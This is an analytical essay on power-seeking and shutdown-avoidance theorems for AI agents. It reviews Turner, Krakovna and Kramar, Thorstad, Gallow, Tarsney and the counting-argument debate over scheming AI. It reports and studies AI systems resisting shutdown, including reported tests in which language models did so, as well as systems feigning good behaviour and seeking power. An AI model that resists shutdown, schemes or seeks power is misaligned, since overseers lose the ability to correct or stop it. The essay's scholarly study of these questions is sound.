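The reward function in a Markov decision process defines good play, while reward in training is a signal that changes the player. If engineers train a neural network on the arcade score, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over many games so that moves followed by a high score become more likely. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this process need not make the score the network's goal. The network may have learned only to head for pellets and turn away from ghosts.

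Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. A Pac-Man player of this kind would rather watch a broken score counter climb than eat pellets that no longer score. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents. In September 2023 he added that the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's choices directly and don't plan with a model of the game. The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. An algorithm that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward seems to be the strongest example for Gwern's view.

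If Turner is right about a given system, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals the system might have. A trained player that dodges ghosts doesn't confirm the Pac-Man claim either, because dying early means a lower arcade score, and training on that score rewards dodging directly. To test the claim, researchers would need to train many players on rearranged rewards, most of them absurd, and count how many still dodge.

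### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli tried to drop the assumption that the agent maximizes reward. They consider any procedure that takes some setting as input and gives a probability for each outcome. The setting can be a reward function or a number on a dial. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a single permutation turns every setting that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely than death. The swapping argument then works as before, and in every orbit at least as many settings favor survival as favor death.

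In the three-outcome game, quite different ways of choosing have this property:

| Way of choosing | Settings that favor survival | Retargetable? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Pick an outcome at random | All | Yes, trivially |
| Die if a dial from 1 to 6 reads 1, otherwise survive | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Always die ("stubborn") | None | No |

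The random chooser survives two times in three whatever the utilities are, so no setting of the utilities makes it favor death, and it can't be retargeted. The stubborn chooser always picks the ghost, however the utilities are rearranged.

Retargetability doesn't always favor survival, because the result depends on what the permutation rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli show this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five actions. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. A player that compares rewards for immediate actions will choose a fatal one in four fifths of the rearrangements. If the player compares final outcomes instead, it will usually climb down, since that leads to nearly all the outcomes. The argument for survival therefore applies only to systems that training can redirect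 among distant outcomes, not just among next moves.

The same game shows how this can depend on the quality of the training algorithm. Suppose the reward at the end of play is a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds. Retargeting then means swapping those four numbers among the items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get its player out of the first room, whatever the four numbers are. It never finds a sword, so changing the value of swords can't affect what it learns.

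An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms finds a sword. If it still trains a player that stays behind with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values will produce a player that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that records how to return to places it has found, to be even more retargetable.

They speculated from this that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since a useful method has to work for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow with capability. They thought the agents of 2022 posed no such danger only because those agents couldn't learn plans complicated enough to resist their designers.

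The link between exploring well and being retargetable is convincing. But retargetability is a property of the training process, not of each agent it produces. A method might produce shutdown-avoiding agents for most reward functions and still produce a compliant one for the reward function its designers use.

### Which goals to expect

Designers don't choose a reward function by shuffling reward values among screens. In 2021 Turner tried to address this with a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to reward functions with shorter computer programs. Each extra bit of program length halves a function's weight.

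Some programs compute reward functions that make immediate death optimal. Adding a few lines that swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's turns such a program into one for a reward function that makes survival optimal. If the added lines are 15 bits long, the new function has at least 1/32,768 of the weight of the old one. Because the swap never turns two different functions into the same one, survival-favoring functions together also have at least 1/32,768 of the total weight of death-favoring ones.

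That is a very weak guarantee. It shows that not every reasonably simple goal is safe, which was Turner's purpose, but functions that favor death could still have more than 99.99% of the weight. Turner expected functions that favor survival to have a far larger share than the guarantee gives them, because many other swaps would add to it, but he couldn't prove that they have a majority. A programming language might happen to make the death-favoring functions especially short. The argument also works in reverse, since a few added lines of code can turn a function that favors cherries into one that favors ghosts.

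Turner also raised the problem that engineers often build rewards from features, such as the number of pellets eaten, and most permutations of such a reward can't be written in terms of those features. For example, one permutation rewards pellets on every screen except two arbitrary ones, and nobody would write that reward function by accident.

Features can also change the odds of survival. Suppose the final screen gives w points for each pellet eaten, and going right always means eating at least one more pellet than dying at once. A far-sighted player should then survive if w is positive and die at once if w is negative. If w is equally likely to be positive or negative, the odds of survival are even, even if going right can lead to thousands of endings.

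Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this whole style of reasoning. They target Joe Carlsmith's argument that training may well produce schemers, AI systems that feign good behavior while pursuing their own goals. He reasons that there are "more" possible schemers because schemers can have almost any goal, while well-behaved systems need fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can only memorize their training data.

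Turner quotes their example at length in a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk). A network learns four-digit addition from a set of sample problems. There are about 100 million possible problems and 20,000 possible sums, and training constrains the network's answers only on the sample. Nearly all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Counting functions would therefore lead one to expect the trained network to fail on new problems, yet it does well on them.

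This objection doesn't affect the Pac-Man theorem, which doesn't cover training, but it seriously weakens the inference from the theorem to a forecast about trained AI systems. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has defended the scheming argument, agreed that counting functions isn't valid, but said his own arguments were about settings of a network's internal numbers, many of which can produce the same function. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to do the counting.

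One reader defended the older worry, arguing that networks avoid memorizing partly because people worked out how to prevent it, so the counting argument was a fair warning until they did. Another forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, similarly limits the argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer result. There usually is such a reason when engineers have trained a system at length on a task they chose.

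Thorstad (2026) makes the objection with a moral example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do creates many more permutations of these values that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

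Thorstad also objects by applying the theorem to a different case. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor entering it. Turner could accept this, as he accepted that a Pac-Man with a googolplex of game-over screens on the left would tend to go left. But then a designer could remove the danger by building Dreamland. If relying on that seems foolish, it is because a capable agent would probably treat all those states as much the same, whereas the count of reward functions assumes that goals are spread evenly over states.

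### Goals that training leaves open

The counting argument is more likely to apply in situations that training never covered. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the reward functions for which an agent's behavior in training was optimal. They call these the training-compatible goals and assume that the agent has learned one of them at random.

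The same training can fit more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could succeed by wanting either the coin or the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent now enters a new state from which it can reach no state that it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. Training has put no limits on the rewards of the states ahead, so Krakovna and Kramar can swap them freely and stay within the training-compatible goals. The proof then resembles the one for Pac-Man, with a difference in how shutdown pays:

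- The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once. It can return again and again to certain other states, which the paper calls recurrent.
- Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state. If it can get there in one step and stay, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at a discount rate of 0.9.
- If shutdown is optimal and V is greater than 1, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the recurrent state. After a swap, the recurrent state pays the higher reward V times over, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

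With n such recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, and their result depends heavily on two of them. One is that rewards are never negative. Since shutdown gives a reward only once, staying on can then only add to the total. If every reward were negative and the agent had no other way to stop the losses, a sufficiently far-sighted agent would always shut down. This could happen in practice, because designers who want a task done quickly often penalize each step.

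The other is the random choice among goals compatible with training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake, a case it has never met. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, it is at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. But real networks learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the point more mildly, saying that the 2023 result replaces the ideal of optimality with one of compatibility with training.

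Thorstad is right that even odds are implausible. But CoinRun shows that training can leave a few natural goals open, with no guarantee that the network will learn the intended one. We need to know which goals a training process leaves open, and we don't learn that by counting permutations. Thorstad himself accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests.

Thorstad recounts that in tests from 2025 and 2026, some language models resisted shutdown in some set-ups, and clearer instructions greatly reduced or removed the resistance. These results neither confirm nor refute the theorem's count over reward functions, because they show how particular trained models respond to particular prompts, while the theorem concerns what would be optimal under every rearrangement of a reward.

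### From survival to power

Even a system that reliably avoids shutdown might do no more than that. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies would gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but they presented this as an extrapolation from their results. Thorstad objects that shutdown avoidance may explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try.

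Thorstad separates three claims that the phrase "instrumental convergence" often covers. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that agents with a wide range of goals will pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorem supports something close to the first.

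*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) similarly distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't spend his life trying to become one. He then considers Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with random desires. In a single decision between two acts, her desires are as likely to favor one as the other. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, for the same reason that certain death did well against randomly moving ghosts.

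When one decision leads to another, Gallow finds that Sia also tends to preserve her desires and to favor acts that give her more choices later. Pac-Man illustrates the second tendency. Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive or to gain resources, for which he finds no better than even odds. If Sia is a disruptive newcomer, for example, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. A reader on LessWrong objected that Gallow's one-off decisions contain nothing like survival, which is valuable because of what the agent can do afterwards. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the result about later choices. A theory of rational choice can't settle whether survival gives an agent more choices, because that depends on the agent's situation, which the rules determine in Pac-Man.

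Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Instead of giving the agent rewards at each step, he considers one that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Its utilities are random. Rearranging them among outcomes doesn't change their probability, and the only pattern ruled out is indifference between all outcomes. Such an agent is strictly more likely to choose one branch over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more.

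This argument for survival differs from the one in Pac-Man. A dead agent has just one future, in which it does nothing. With some idealization, a living agent could get the same future by doing nothing, so survival only adds options. In Pac-Man, each move also removes an option, because a player who goes right can never reach the game-over screen on the left. The idealization can fail outside the game too. For example, if engineers would replace an agent that shuts down, shutting down leads to a different future from staying on and doing nothing.

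When neither branch contains the other, Tarsney compares them by relabeling outcomes, as Turner does, and gets only the weak result that the larger branch is at least as likely to be chosen. He gives an example in which the extra option makes no difference. All the lotteries give the third outcome a chance of 1/6:

| Branch | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Down, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 |
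| Down, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Both options on the lower branch beat the upper one exactly when the agent prefers the second outcome to the first. The agent is therefore as likely to go up as down, despite having two options below and one above.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which choice gives it more power. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about anything has everyone else's options as well as its own. The exception matters because people fear this case most. But Tarsney's agents also have random goals, so the doubts about treating a trained system's goals as random apply here.

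### Turner's change of mind

Early on, a critic on the forum told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner disagreed, comparing his theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a crude model to be refined later. He eventually wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree," though he still thought the theorems offered interesting insight into agents that plan using internal goals.

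On May 16, 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his 2021 forum post on the theorem. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment," the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. His reasons were that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. He also wrote that the later work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

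In the 2024 memo, he gave up that defense as well. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both papers. He also wrote that he had wasted thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers.

The memo's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Turner argues against the idea that a language model will start scheming after ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback, and he explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. He also lists dangers he takes seriously, including people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large-scale projects.

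In the comments, a reader asked about systems trained for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions in rich environments, until they learn to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner conceded that building such systems might be seriously unwise. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, and that agency might be broad in scope. He thought such training was more dangerous than pretraining a language model, but he didn't think it was obvious that it would end in disaster by default.
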